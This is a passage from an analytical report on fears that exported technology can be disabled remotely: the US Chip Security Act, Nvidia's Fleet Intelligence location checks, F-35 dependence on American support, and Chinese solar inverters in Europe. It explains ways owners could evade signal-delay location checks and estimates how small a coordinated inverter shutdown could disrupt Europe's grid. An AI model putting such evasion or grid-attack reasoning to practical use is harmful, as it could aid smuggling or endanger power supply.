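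Nobody doubted that Nvidia had the technical skill to add controls. Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately assured him they could carry out the tracking his bill requires, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). His account is evidence of that skill, but not of a hidden function in the chips.

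There are better reasons to believe Reber. Nvidia would risk sales worldwide if someone exposed a secret switch, and many engineers would probably have to know about it. Chinese laboratories have also had H20s to examine since 2024, and Beijing would have gained a lot by publishing proof of a switch. It has published none, which is evidence against a crude switch that a competent team could find, but weaker evidence against a well-hidden one. A government that found a switch might also prefer to keep quiet and learn to use it.

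Reber's post calls for "independent validation" of product security, but he does not name anyone outside Nvidia who has checked the chips for switches. A Chinese regulator may also hesitate to trust him because he spent more than ten years in technology and security roles for the US government. He could be honest and still be wrong, since an intelligence agency might tamper with chips during manufacture or shipping without telling Nvidia. On the public evidence, his denial is probably true of what Nvidia itself designed, but buyers cannot be certain that the chips they receive have no kill switch.

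He also promised that Nvidia's chips "never will be" built with such functions, which the company cannot guarantee. Jensen Huang, who had returned as chief executive by the end of November 2026, told a Senate committee on 3 December that "the U.S. government sets policy, and NVIDIA's responsibility is to comply fully" (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Huang was trying to reassure senators about smuggling, but a foreign customer could reasonably conclude that Nvidia would build a switch if Congress ordered it to.

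## Location checks in the Chip Security Act and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2026 Congress was close to ordering Nvidia to help track its exported chips, though not to disable them. The Chip Security Act would require evidence that exported AI chips have not ended up in China or another embargoed country. The CAC probably had this bill in mind when it summoned Nvidia. Nvidia has already begun to demand similar evidence from some customers through its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence.

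Neither the software nor the bill's main requirement would let anyone disable a chip. But a government that wanted to disable particular chips would first have to find them, as Ukraine had to identify Russian Starlink terminals before cutting them off. Foreign buyers therefore have reason to ask whether location checks could later be used to help disable chips.

### Why Washington wants to find exported chips

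US officials have few ways to check whether a chip went where its export licence allowed. In December 2025 US prosecutors announced that a Texas businessman and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025 the businessman and his company had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 GPUs, using false paperwork to hide what the goods were and where they were going. More than $50 million of the money came from China. At $35,000 a chip, roughly the Chinese price of an H200 in late 2025, $160 million would buy about 4,600 chips.

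The prosecutors also charged two other men. In one of those cases, they alleged that buyers had claimed the GPUs were for customers in the United States or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand. Workers in American warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a company that apparently did not exist.

Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. In his prepared statement, he maintained that Nvidia had not knowingly sold advanced chips to any company that diverted them (CBS News, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

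The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, was also worried about chips that never enter China. He described reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A location check can't detect this, because the chip is where it is licensed to be.

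### What the Act would require

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version of the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, objected to the bill that month. In June, Representative Bill Huizenga offered a further revision as an amendment to the annual defence bill, printed as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

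The U.S. House of Representatives' July 2025 redraft of the *Chip Security Act* (2025) shows the original wording alongside the new text. The requirements were looser in the June amendment than in the original.

| Clause | Original wording, 2025 | Amendment of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| What the check must establish | The chip's location | Whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern" |
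| Reports to BIS | Licence holders must report credible signs of diversion or tampering | The final rule "may include" a duty to report failed checks |
| Further mechanisms to study | Protection against tampering, checks on a chip's workload, and ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function | Protection against tampering, and any other suitable method of preventing unauthorised use |
| After the study | Commerce must require the mechanisms it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |

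Under the June version of the bill, Commerce could accept alternatives to tracking, either periodic audits at the buyer's site or regular statements from an approved company that keeps secure control of the chips and can account for all of them. It could also require a location check by signal delay, or another method that gives "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted a chip. The requirements could differ by region and customer, so a trusted American cloud company might only have to sign statements while a new data centre in Malaysia had to undergo location checks.

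The reporting clause also changed several times. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, said the March version directed Commerce to require reports of credible information about diversion. Under the June version, Commerce would not have to require reports. If it did, companies would have a reasonable time to repair a failed check before having to report.

This grace period is sensible, because most failures would probably have innocent causes. If Commerce required daily checks on 100,000 chips and 0.1% failed each day because of network faults or maintenance, officials would get 100 false alerts a day. Even a large smuggling operation might add only a few more.

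Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the audits are too predictable and the deadlines too long. The March text calls for "periodic" audits, and an owner who knows when inspectors are coming could move or replace chips beforehand. Rehman, who has no legal training, compares the audits unfavourably with nuclear inspections, which include surprise visits.

The deadlines are slow by the standards of AI. If the president signed the June version at the end of December 2026, Commerce would have until late July 2027 to report to Congress and until the end of that year to issue a final rule. Its first study of stronger mechanisms would be due at the end of 2028, and the resulting requirements might not arrive until 2030. Commerce could move faster than these deadlines require.

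None of the bill's requirements would apply to chips in the United States, a gap that matters in cases like the one prosecutors described in 2025. A smuggler could buy chips for a supposed American customer and export them without declaring them, and the chips would never have needed a location check. Nvidia could close much of this gap by putting the same software on every data centre GPU it sells, but the bill would not require it to.

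Commerce would gain one power that covers chips already abroad. It could keep a record of exported chips, with the location and current user of each, and require companies along the supply chain to provide the information. The record would help investigators look for smugglers. If the United States ever acquired the means to disable the chips remotely, it could also use the record to identify which ones to disable.

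By early December the bill had a good chance of becoming law. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to attach it to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The defence bill would also include a softer version of the MATCH Act that would let ASML apply for permission to service restricted machines in China, and the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico calling Scott's support a "significant endorsement". Negotiators could still change the wording before the final vote.

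### Whether the study clauses leave room for a kill switch

Opponents of the bill have worried most about the mechanisms that agencies would assess after the first requirement took effect. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the original bills could lead to mechanisms that check what a chip is computing or change how it functions, "either through performance degradation or a kill switch". The Senate version would also have involved the Defense Department in the assessment.

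This was a fair reading of the original. The clause told officials to examine "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, and it is hard to think of a useful modification that would not slow or stop the chips. Officials could also recommend new mechanisms for any national security or foreign policy purpose, and Commerce would have had to require any it found appropriate.

The June amendment drops the clauses on modifying functionality and checking workloads, along with the broad purpose. Officials would still study ways to prevent "tampering, disabling, or other manipulating", but the study is about protecting chips from interference.

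The critics' remaining argument rests on the last item in the list, any other method that Commerce considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. A switch that stopped a smuggled chip would prevent such use. The amendment also lets Commerce implement "additional mechanisms" after the study but doesn't describe them.

Supporters answer with a rule of construction, a clause that limits how courts and officials may interpret a law. Under this clause, nothing in the section may be "construed to direct the Secretary" of Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area, much as DMG MORI's lock does for a machine tool. The 2025 redraft already contains the same language.

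The Center for AI Safety Action Fund treats this as a ban, but Commerce might still cite the word "direct" to claim that Congress left it free to choose a kill switch. Another part of the rule preserves Commerce's existing enforcement powers, and BIS can already attach conditions to individual export licences.

A commerce secretary who tried this would face serious obstacles. The amendment requires officials to prioritize reducing cybersecurity risks when they develop stronger mechanisms, and to report to Congress on new vulnerabilities that each method might introduce. Companies would surely sue, and a judge might doubt that Congress had implicitly permitted something it named as an example of what it was not requiring.

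The latest text therefore addresses most of the critics' objections, but a foreign buyer who wanted a firm guarantee would need the clause to forbid Commerce from requiring a kill switch.

### How signal delay locates a chip

A location check can use response time instead of relying on the chip to report its own location. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and returns the result, and the server measures how long this took. The signature shows which chip answered, and because the number is new each time, the owner cannot prepare the answer in advance.

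Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and it has to travel there and back. The chip's greatest possible distance from the server is therefore

distance ≤ 200 km × (round-trip time in milliseconds) ÷ 2.

If a chip replies within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,000 kilometres of the server that contacted it. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but cannot make it look closer, because the signal cannot travel faster than light.

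This is often precise enough to tell countries apart. Hainan, an island at China's southern tip, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 20 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore over fibre. A 10-millisecond reply would therefore rule out mainland China. Radio and laser links through air or space carry signals faster, at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, but even over those links, a 10-millisecond reply would mean the chip was within 1,500 kilometres of the server.

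A slow reply is much less informative. If the reply takes 25 milliseconds, the chip might be in China, or in the next building with a poor connection. Cables rarely run straight, routers add delays, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the radius of the circle in which the chip could be.

The method works badly near a border. The bill's destinations of concern include every country under a US arms embargo, which covers Iran as well as China. Dubai is more than 2,000 kilometres from China but only about 150 from the Iranian coast. To show that a chip in Dubai is not in Iran, the server would need a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds, so it would have to be close by. A server in Mumbai, roughly 1,900 kilometres away, could not confirm this on its own. A worldwide system would need many trusted servers near the data centres they check.

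Even a dense network of servers could not identify the building a chip is in. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. Light covers that distance and back in a third of a millisecond, so a small router delay can hide the difference between two neighbouring data centres. The check also does not identify who is using the chip.

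Owners have other ways around the check, and the simplest is to leave the chip switched off or disconnected. If about 600,000 H200s really were in storage in Hong Kong in November, none of them could have responded to a server until someone plugged it in. An owner who wanted to use a diverted chip could disconnect it from the internet, and the check would fail without revealing the chip's location.

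To pass the check from the wrong country, the owner would have to copy the chip's private key into a device near the server. That is difficult if the key is well protected inside the chip, but Voltgrid News also reports a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. Location checks would probably catch careless smugglers and make smuggling harder for the rest. They would work best alongside site visits, which can show whether a chip that has stopped responding is broken, in storage or gone.

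### What Fleet Intelligence collects

In December 2025, when reports of location tracking were already circulating, Nvidia previewed the software that became Fleet Intelligence. In the announcement, Nvidia described it as an "opt-in, customer-installed service" that would help data centres save energy and find failing equipment. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported that Nvidia made the software generally available, free of charge, in May 2026.

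The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server that contains GPUs. The agent gathers readings on power, temperature, workload levels, network connections, errors and software versions, and sends them to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The customer sees the results on a dashboard, by data centre or for the whole company. Nvidia also collects anonymous information about faults across all its customers and plans to use it to predict failures.

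The software can also use attestation to check whether someone has tampered with a GPU. Nvidia said at the general release that the GPU measures its own firmware and settings and signs the measurements with a key Nvidia can recognise. A separate Nvidia service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or whenever the customer asks for it.

Neither announcement presented the software mainly as a way to locate chips, but EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it assesses location from server data and communications delay, broadly the method in the Chip Security Act. A customer who installed it in May to find overheating servers also installed much of what an export inspector would want.

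Nvidia says the agent is read-only and cannot change a GPU's settings or operation. The company publishes the agent's source code, so customers can check this claim and inspect the data before sending it. That is much better evidence than Nvidia has offered about its firmware. But customers cannot inspect Nvidia's cloud service in the same way, and the agent's code does not show what a signed firmware update could do to the chip.

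Fleet Intelligence supports attestation on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper family, which includes the H100 and H200 chips in the $160 million smuggling case. The agent can report on Hopper chips, but without attestation a dishonest operator can more easily run altered software that sends false readings. The check is therefore weakest on chips that smugglers are known to have sold to China. It will become more useful as newer chips replace them.

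### From option to condition of sale

In its 30 November 2026 announcement about the new requirement for neoclouds outside the United States, Nvidia described Fleet Intelligence as a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia said the tool covered more than 100,000 data centre GPUs. That is a small number for the company, since ByteDance alone reportedly had American licences to buy up to 100,000 H200s.

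Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia's announcement gave no start date, list of chip models or penalty for refusing, and did not state whether BIS would receive data outside audits. The penalty matters most because it would determine how much power Nvidia gains over customers. Nvidia could refuse to sell more chips to an operator that stopped reporting, or it could withdraw support for the chips the operator already had, a form of service withdrawal that requires no kill switch.

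Foster claimed earlier that month that Nvidia had privately assured him it could do the tracking. The chip industry opposed the bill at the time, Newsroom America notes. Only Foster's side of the conversation is public, but Nvidia's later conduct supports him. Eighteen days after the account appeared, the company announced that it would make customers use location software it had already released. Nvidia could still have had honest objections to the bill, since a company that can build something may prefer to decide for itself who has to use it.

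At the hearing on 3 December, senators focused on smuggling and on Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. Scott's opening statement did not mention disabling chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, supported all three bills and told Huang that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to", Faisal reports. That is a modest demand, which signal delay can often meet. Huang's written promise to comply fully with US policy was not limited to tracking.

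In 2025 Nvidia denied having kill switches, backdoors and spyware, and mandatory location reporting is consistent with the literal terms of that denial. Fleet Intelligence cannot stop a chip, and it is not a backdoor, since the customer knows about it and installs it. "Spyware" is the closest of the three terms, but it usually means software that watches people without their knowledge. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) quotes the company as writing that there is no such thing as "a 'good' secret backdoor", and Nvidia has been open about Fleet Intelligence.

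In December 2025, Nvidia was also careful to say that its GPUs have no "hardware tracking technology", which can remain true even if software tracks them. A customer who took the statement as a promise that Nvidia would not track its chips would feel misled a year later, though Nvidia never quite promised this.

The requirement is much harder to reconcile with Reber's view that users should choose and control such tools. Nvidia changed the terms in less than a year, under pressure from Congress. A buyer might reasonably wonder whether similar pressure would lead Nvidia to change its position on kill switches.

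A later off switch could also use this system for much of the communication it needs. With attestation, a GPU already proves its identity to an Nvidia server every day, and the server returns a pass or a fail. At present, a fail appears on the customer's dashboard. If new firmware made a chip halt after a week without a pass, each pass would become permission to run for another week. Nobody has announced such firmware, and Nvidia would have to write it, sign it and get operators to install it.

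This partly supports the CAC's notice of July 2025, which claimed that tracking and remote shutdown technologies for Nvidia's chips were mature. The claim about tracking was close to the truth, since Nvidia released a tracking product within a year. But Fleet Intelligence is not evidence that the H20 contained a hidden tracker, and nothing public since then has confirmed the claim about shutdown.

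### Reactions abroad

China opposed the Chip Security Act when Congress moved to add it to the defence bill in July 2026. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes the move as a new escalation in the rivalry between the two countries. Beijing was objecting to all three chip measures, so we cannot tell from its protest how much it minded location checks in particular. Chinese companies that buy chips legally would have little to fear from a check that confirms they are in China, but smuggling networks and their customers would have reason to worry. Chinese officials could also point to the checks when urging companies to buy domestic chips, as they did with the H20.

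The first effects in Southeast Asia are on companies. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers there must join the monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) notes that new American rules on remote access also focus on Malaysia and Singapore. An honest operator in either country may welcome a way to prove that it still has its chips, particularly if the alternative is a ban on sales to the whole region. Customers who rent its computers for confidential work may like the arrangement less, although the agent collects data about the machines and not the work.

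Malaysia had already shown that it would cooperate. In July 2025 its trade ministry began requiring a permit to export or transship advanced American AI chips. A government that controls this trade itself has less reason to object to the seller checking where the chips are, though it may object to the location data being sent to Washington. The June amendment addresses this problem by directing Commerce to explain how the rules would work in countries whose laws restrict the movement of data, and to be flexible where necessary.

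No Gulf government appears to have responded publicly to either the bill or Nvidia's requirement, perhaps because some Gulf buyers have already accepted conditions on their chip purchases. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42, of the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, of Saudi Arabia, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips each, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements. For such buyers, a location check adds little to the conditions for getting chips they could not otherwise buy.

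The bill's drafters allowed for the possibility that some buyers would object to the checks. The Commerce Department would have to compare foreign AI chips with American ones every year. It could waive the requirements, after giving Congress 30 days' notice, if they unduly burdened American companies and foreign chips without such checks had become plentiful enough to undermine them. So far the main alternative is Chinese chips, which are in short supply even in China, so buyers elsewhere who dislike the checks have few other options.

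## The F-35 and the fears of allied buyers

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that the American company Lockheed Martin builds for the US armed forces and 19 foreign partners and customers, most of them American allies. In 2025 several of these allies began to worry that the United States could disable jets it had sold them, though they had less reason than China to expect Washington to turn their equipment against them.

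### How the claim spread

In early March 2025 the Trump administration paused military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing intelligence with it. The administration resumed both within about a week, but by then an older claim had resurfaced that the United States could remotely switch off an ally's F-35s. *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, an article from the American defence news site TWZ, reports that news outlets in Belgium, Switzerland, Germany and the United Kingdom ran stories on the claim. Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch Pentagon Denies F35 Rumours* suggests that the claim began as an unsubstantiated rumour on social media.

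One named person in the defence industry supported the claim that the F-35 has a kill switch. Joachim Schranzhofer, head of communications at the German company Hensoldt, told the newspaper Bild that it was "more than just a rumor", SOFX reported. He added that it would be much easier to ground the jet through its mission planning system, a view closer to what most experts believe. Hensoldt has worked with Lockheed, but Schranzhofer is a spokesman, and his company also makes radar for the Eurofighter, a European rival to the F-35.

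### What the denials covered

On 5 March Belgium's chief of defence, General Frederik Vansina, told a newspaper, "We have no indication that this is possible." He added that the F-35 "is not a remote-controlled aircraft". Two days later the Swiss defence department ruled out any remote control or blocking of the jet through its electronics, in a statement that the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, republished as *Switzerland Can Use the F-35A Independently*. Lockheed emailed journalists on 8 March to point them to the Belgian and Swiss rebuttals.

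The F-35 Joint Program Office, the Pentagon office that manages the jet for all its users, replied on 18 March in a statement printed in Breaking Defense's *No, there’s no ‘kill switch’* (2025): "There is no kill switch." Lockheed told reporters the same day that it gives every customer the systems and data needed to keep the jet in service, according to Fortune (2025).

These denials are probably true. Nobody has produced evidence of a switch, and independent specialists who worry about allied dependence agree that there isn't one. But the number of denials makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In its email about the rumours, Lockheed pointed to statements by Belgium and Switzerland, which are customers and know the jet's software less well than Lockheed does.

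Denying that the F-35 has a kill switch also does not address the larger fear of service withdrawal. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security told Breaking Defense that the jet had no electronic kill switch, but that foreign F-35s "would quickly be hobbled" without American maintenance, spare parts and computer networks. Rasmus Jarlov, a Danish member of parliament who had helped choose the F-35, wrote on social media that whether or not a switch existed, the United States could "certainly disable the planes" by stopping the supply of parts (19FortyFive).

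The programme office promised all users "the full functionality and support they require". Buyers had to take this promise on trust, and their trust had declined. An expert could in principle check what is inside a jet, but not how a government will behave in ten years. Richard Aboulafia, an aviation analyst, said in MPR News' *Trump’s handling of Ukraine and tariffs has NATO rethinking the U.S.-made F-35* (2025) that the rumours probably showed an absence of trust even if the switch was a myth.

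### What the jet needs from the United States

An F-35 depends on a ground-based computer network called ALIS, which the programme is replacing with ODIN. The network orders parts and tracks maintenance. Before a flight, crews use it to load mission data files, which describe enemy radars and air defences. The jet uses these files to identify threats from faint signals and to plot the route on which enemies are least likely to detect it. After the flight, the network collects what the sensors recorded, which specialists use to update the files.

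A US Air Force unit programs and tests the F-35's mission data files for eleven countries, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Denmark and Japan. Those countries pay the whole cost, but US policy bars them from running independent tests outside the continental United States. Britain asked for its own reprogramming laboratory, but Washington finally refused in 2009, according to the aviation journalist Bill Sweetman, quoted by TWZ.

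If American officials blocked an ally's access to the same network, the ally's crews might be unable to load a new mission, and the effect would look much like a remote shutdown. TWZ also considers the possibility that Washington could send harmful data through the network. It does not establish that this is feasible, and it notes that doing so would breach the contract and might endanger other F-35s. Several countries have built firewalls to protect their own data in the network.

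Spare parts come from a shared worldwide pool. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, explains that since 2012 the parts have belonged to the US government until someone installs them on an aircraft. Canada's defence department has confirmed that this applies to parts for its jets (19FortyFive). Stephen Saideman, a Canadian scholar of international affairs, said in CP24's *F-35 spare parts will be U.S. property until installed on Canadian planes* (2025) that reliable access to parts for 40 years was one of the jet's main selling points. An ally in a serious dispute with Washington would probably use the parts in its own warehouses whoever owned them, but it could not force more deliveries from the pool.

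Buyers also cannot do many repairs themselves. Manufacturers seal much of the jet's critical electronics for export control reasons, so users have to send them to designated facilities. Lockheed and the engine maker, Pratt & Whitney, hold much of the technical data. GAO found that even American military mechanics cannot fix some corrosion without a contractor's help.

Engines could become a bigger problem as the fleet ages. All 123 F-35 engines that Pratt & Whitney delivered in 2024 were late, and the same factories supply parts for new engines and for repairs. Older engines will soon need mid-life servicing, so demand for those parts will rise even if no government interferes.

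Israel negotiated terms that let it fly its F-35s outside the ALIS/ODIN network, install its own software and do the heaviest maintenance at home. It still needs parts from abroad, though it seems to have extra sources. No other operator had such a deal by March 2025.

### How long a fleet could fly without support

In 2016 the Pentagon's F-35 chief, Lieutenant General Chris Bogdan, said that the jets could fly for at least 30 days without the ALIS software, and that none of its tasks was absolutely critical to combat (Fortune (2016)). The 30-day figure is one of the few made public, but it covers only the loss of the software. A complete cut-off would also stop deliveries of parts and outside repairs.

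Parts would probably run short first. Units keep few spares because the programme relies on just-in-time delivery, and TWZ warned that a break in the supply during a war would make aircraft unusable very quickly. Even with full support, US F-35s could perform at least one of their missions only 44% of the time in the 2025 fiscal year, and all of their missions only 25% of the time, according to GAO. Some of the recent decline in these rates came from new jets that arrived with delayed software, so allied fleets may do better.

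A fleet of 30 jets would have about 13 usable ones at the start of a cut-off if it matched the American rate. If shortages then grounded a tenth of the remaining usable jets each week, a figure chosen only for illustration, about 9 would be left after four weeks and 4 after twelve. Mechanics could slow the decline by taking parts from grounded jets, while heavy wartime flying would speed it up.

The jets would become less useful in combat before they stopped flying. A mission data file remains usable but grows less accurate as an enemy moves its air defences or changes its radar signals. Pettyjohn said F-35s without software updates could still fly but would be much more likely to be shot down. The Swiss defence department says the jet processes its sensor data on board and can operate effectively without a data link or satellite navigation. This is a good reason to expect a cut-off fleet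 to fight well at first.

This evidence suggests that the jets would remain almost fully useful for a few weeks, then could do limited flying, such as patrols in friendly airspace, for perhaps a few months. The estimate is rough because it depends on how many parts a country holds. GAO found that even the Pentagon lacked records of how many F-35 parts it had bought and where they all were.

### Whether allies should worry about a cut-off

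Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at the British think tank RUSI, agrees that the absence of a kill switch is "only partial comfort". But in RUSI's *US Weapons and European Capability Gaps*, he argues that if Washington cut off support during a war, an ally would have far greater problems than its F-35s. The United States would be actively stopping the ally from defending itself, and European countries also depend on American forces to destroy enemy air defences, jam radars and resupply munitions. He advises European governments to keep buying the jet because Europe makes nothing equivalent.

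This is persuasive for a Russian attack on NATO, the case he has in mind. It is less persuasive for Denmark, because Trump has refused to rule out using force to take Greenland, a Danish territory. The United States could also threaten to end support to win a dispute that never becomes a war. The pause in American aid to Ukraine made such a threat easier to imagine. An ally that might face one has reason to care how long its jets could fly without American support, even if it would never fight Russia without American help.

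### What buyers decided

| Country | Decision | Concern about disabling | Other main factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | Had made no commitment when its minister voiced doubts in March 2025 | Possible loss of parts or updates | Distrust of Washington |
| Spain | Ruled out the F-35 in August 2025 | Not a stated reason | European industry |
| Switzerland | Expects about 30 jets instead of 36 | Government rejected the claim | Price |
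| Canada | Committed to 16 of 88, with the rest under review | Control over parts and upgrades | Trade war, annexation threats, jobs, price |
| Denmark | Announced 16 more jets in October 2025 | A leading lawmaker feared a halt in parts | Greenland |
| Germany | Keeping its order for 35 | Not a stated reason | Nuclear role |

Kirby's *Friends like these* describes how Portugal's outgoing defence minister questioned a possible F-35 purchase because he doubted American reliability. Gizmodo noted that neither he nor Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, mentioned a kill switch. Portugal had not ordered any F-35s, so only a future sale was at risk. Spain's defence ministry said it would choose between the Eurofighter and FCAS, a fighter Spain has been developing with France and Germany. Spain has factories and engineers working on both aircraft, so it would have reason to prefer them even if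 it fully trusted Washington.

Larson (2026), in *Switzerland Is Cutting Back on Its Lockheed Martin F-35A Joint Strike Fighter*, attributes Switzerland's smaller order to cost, which suggests it was not a reaction to the rumours. The Swiss had agreed to buy 36 jets for about 6.035 billion francs, but a parliamentary committee found that the fixed price they had counted on never existed. Keeping all 36 would cost 1.1 billion francs more, so the government plans to ask for 394 million and accept a smaller fleet. According to *Air2030*, a text by the Swiss defence department (VBS), the government is keeping the F-35 partly because it now gives more weight to air defence than to everyday air policing.

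Canada's motives are the hardest to separate. It agreed to buy 88 jets in January 2023, and Carney ordered a review in March 2025 amid Trump's tariffs and threats to annex the country. The Canadian Press' *Canada receives its first F-35 jets from U.S., as full order remains* (2026) reports that Trump had also mused about selling allies jets with reduced capabilities. The review was due to end in 2025 but was still open when the first two jets arrived in October 2026. The defence minister, David McGuinty, said then that the government would take all the time it needed and would consider industrial benefits, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada still reviewing F-35 purchase after RCAF received its first jets* (2026).

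The Swedish company Saab is offering to build its Gripen fighter in Canada with several large Canadian aerospace firms (Pugliese, 2026, *If Canada picks the Gripen fighter, these local firms would help Saab*). Saab has tried to shift the debate from the F-35's superior technology to control over the aircraft, while Lockheed replies that its customers already get what they need to maintain their jets independently (19FortyFive). Cost is also a concern in Canada, whose procurement chief, a former fighter pilot, once called the F-35 unaffordable (Buckby, 2026, *Canada Signed an Agreement to Buy 88 Lockheed Martin F-35A Fighter Jets*).

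Industry sources say Ottawa is considering a mixed fleet of more than 88 aircraft (Charron, 2026, *Ottawa eying larger fighter jet fleet of F-35s and Gripens, according to*). Buying some Gripens would reduce Canada's reliance on Lockheed, but the current Gripen has an American engine. The Swiss defence department says all Western fighters use American systems for satellite navigation and secure data links.

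Denmark had the clearest reason to distrust Washington. Jarlov, who chaired parliament's defence committee, called American weapons a security risk and wanted to avoid them if at all possible. Seven months later, the government nevertheless announced that it would expand its F-35 fleet from 27 to 43. A country that has trained pilots and built bases for one fighter can add more of them much more easily than it can add a second type. Germany needed the F-35 to replace its Tornados in NATO's nuclear mission. Its first jets should arrive in 2027, and the fleet should reach full operating capability in 2030 (Janes).

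None of these governments has said it changed an order because it believed the F-35 had a kill switch. General distrust of Washington, including fear of losing support, clearly influenced Canada and Portugal. Buyers with F-35s already in service had few good alternatives. Bronk estimated that Britain would need a decade and vast investment to build a credible force without the jet.

In 2019 the United States expelled an ally, Turkey, from the F-35 programme, mainly for buying Russian S-400 air defence missiles. It blocked delivery of jets that Turkey had paid for, and Turkish companies lost their work making parts. On 1 December 2026 Trump said that Turkey would get its F-35s because it was getting rid of the S-400s, according to Aviation Week's *Trump Green-Lights F-35s For Turkey* (2026). The pressure seems to have worked, but it took seven years, and in the meantime Turkey developed and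 flew its own stealth fighter.

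## Chinese-made solar inverters and buses in Europe

Western buyers suspect that Chinese makers could disable their products remotely, much as Beijing suspected of Nvidia. Chinese companies supply most of the inverters that connect Europe's solar panels to the grid, and a large part of Oslo's electric bus fleet. They can reach many of these machines over the internet after selling them. European governments have mostly responded by restricting the inverters, while Oslo's transport operator took a bus apart to find out what its maker could do.

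### Why a grid needs its inverters running

Solar panels and batteries produce direct current, but homes and factories use alternating current. An inverter converts one into the other and adjusts how much power the panels deliver. All of the world's almost 3 terawatts of solar capacity needs inverters to work, according to the International Energy Agency's commentary *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity* (2026), and modern inverters usually have an internet connection.

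A grid has to produce almost exactly as much power as its users consume at every moment. If many inverters shut off at once, the remaining power stations have to cover the gap. For the first few seconds the energy comes from their heavy spinning generators, which slow down, and the frequency of the whole grid falls with them. It initially falls at roughly this rate:

rate of fall = 50 Hz × (lost power) ÷ (2 × energy stored in the spinning generators).

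Suppose the spinning generators on a large grid store 1,500 gigawatt-seconds of energy. Losing 3 gigawatts of supply would lower the frequency by 0.05 hertz a second, which leaves time for reserve plants to respond. Losing 30 gigawatts would lower it by 0.5 hertz a second. If the reserves didn't respond, the frequency would fall from 50 to 49 hertz in two seconds, when European equipment starts cutting off customers automatically. Solar panels have no spinning mass, so a grid tends to have less stored energy on sunny days, when inverters supply the most power.

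Grid operators in continental Europe keep about 3 gigawatts of fast reserve for sudden losses, which is probably why experts told Reuters in 2025 that control over 3 to 4 gigawatts could cause widespread disruption. Christoph Podewils, head of the European Solar Manufacturing Council (ESMC), a trade group, gave DW a higher figure, roughly 10 gigawatts.

Either amount is small compared with what Chinese companies have sold. ESMC, whose members compete with them, estimates that Chinese-made inverters serve over 200 gigawatts of Europe's solar capacity, which totalled 338 gigawatts at the end of 2024. In a letter to the European Commission, Groothuis (2025), a member of the European Parliament, attributed 219 gigawatts to six Chinese vendors, including more than 115 to Huawei. An attack at night would remove no solar output, but on a sunny day, with 200 gigawatts of panels running at half capacity,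 an attacker could remove 3 gigawatts by stopping only 3% of them.

The European Parliament's *Toolbox to restrict risky photovoltaic (PV) inverters from European electricity grid*, a written question to the Commission, points out that Spain's grid collapsed after losing 2.2 gigawatts. This is a weak comparison for a remote shutdown of inverters, because investigators traced the April 2025 blackout mainly to voltage that rose out of control. But inverters also help regulate voltage, so an intruder might do serious harm by changing their settings without switching any off.

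### The Deye shutdown of November 2024

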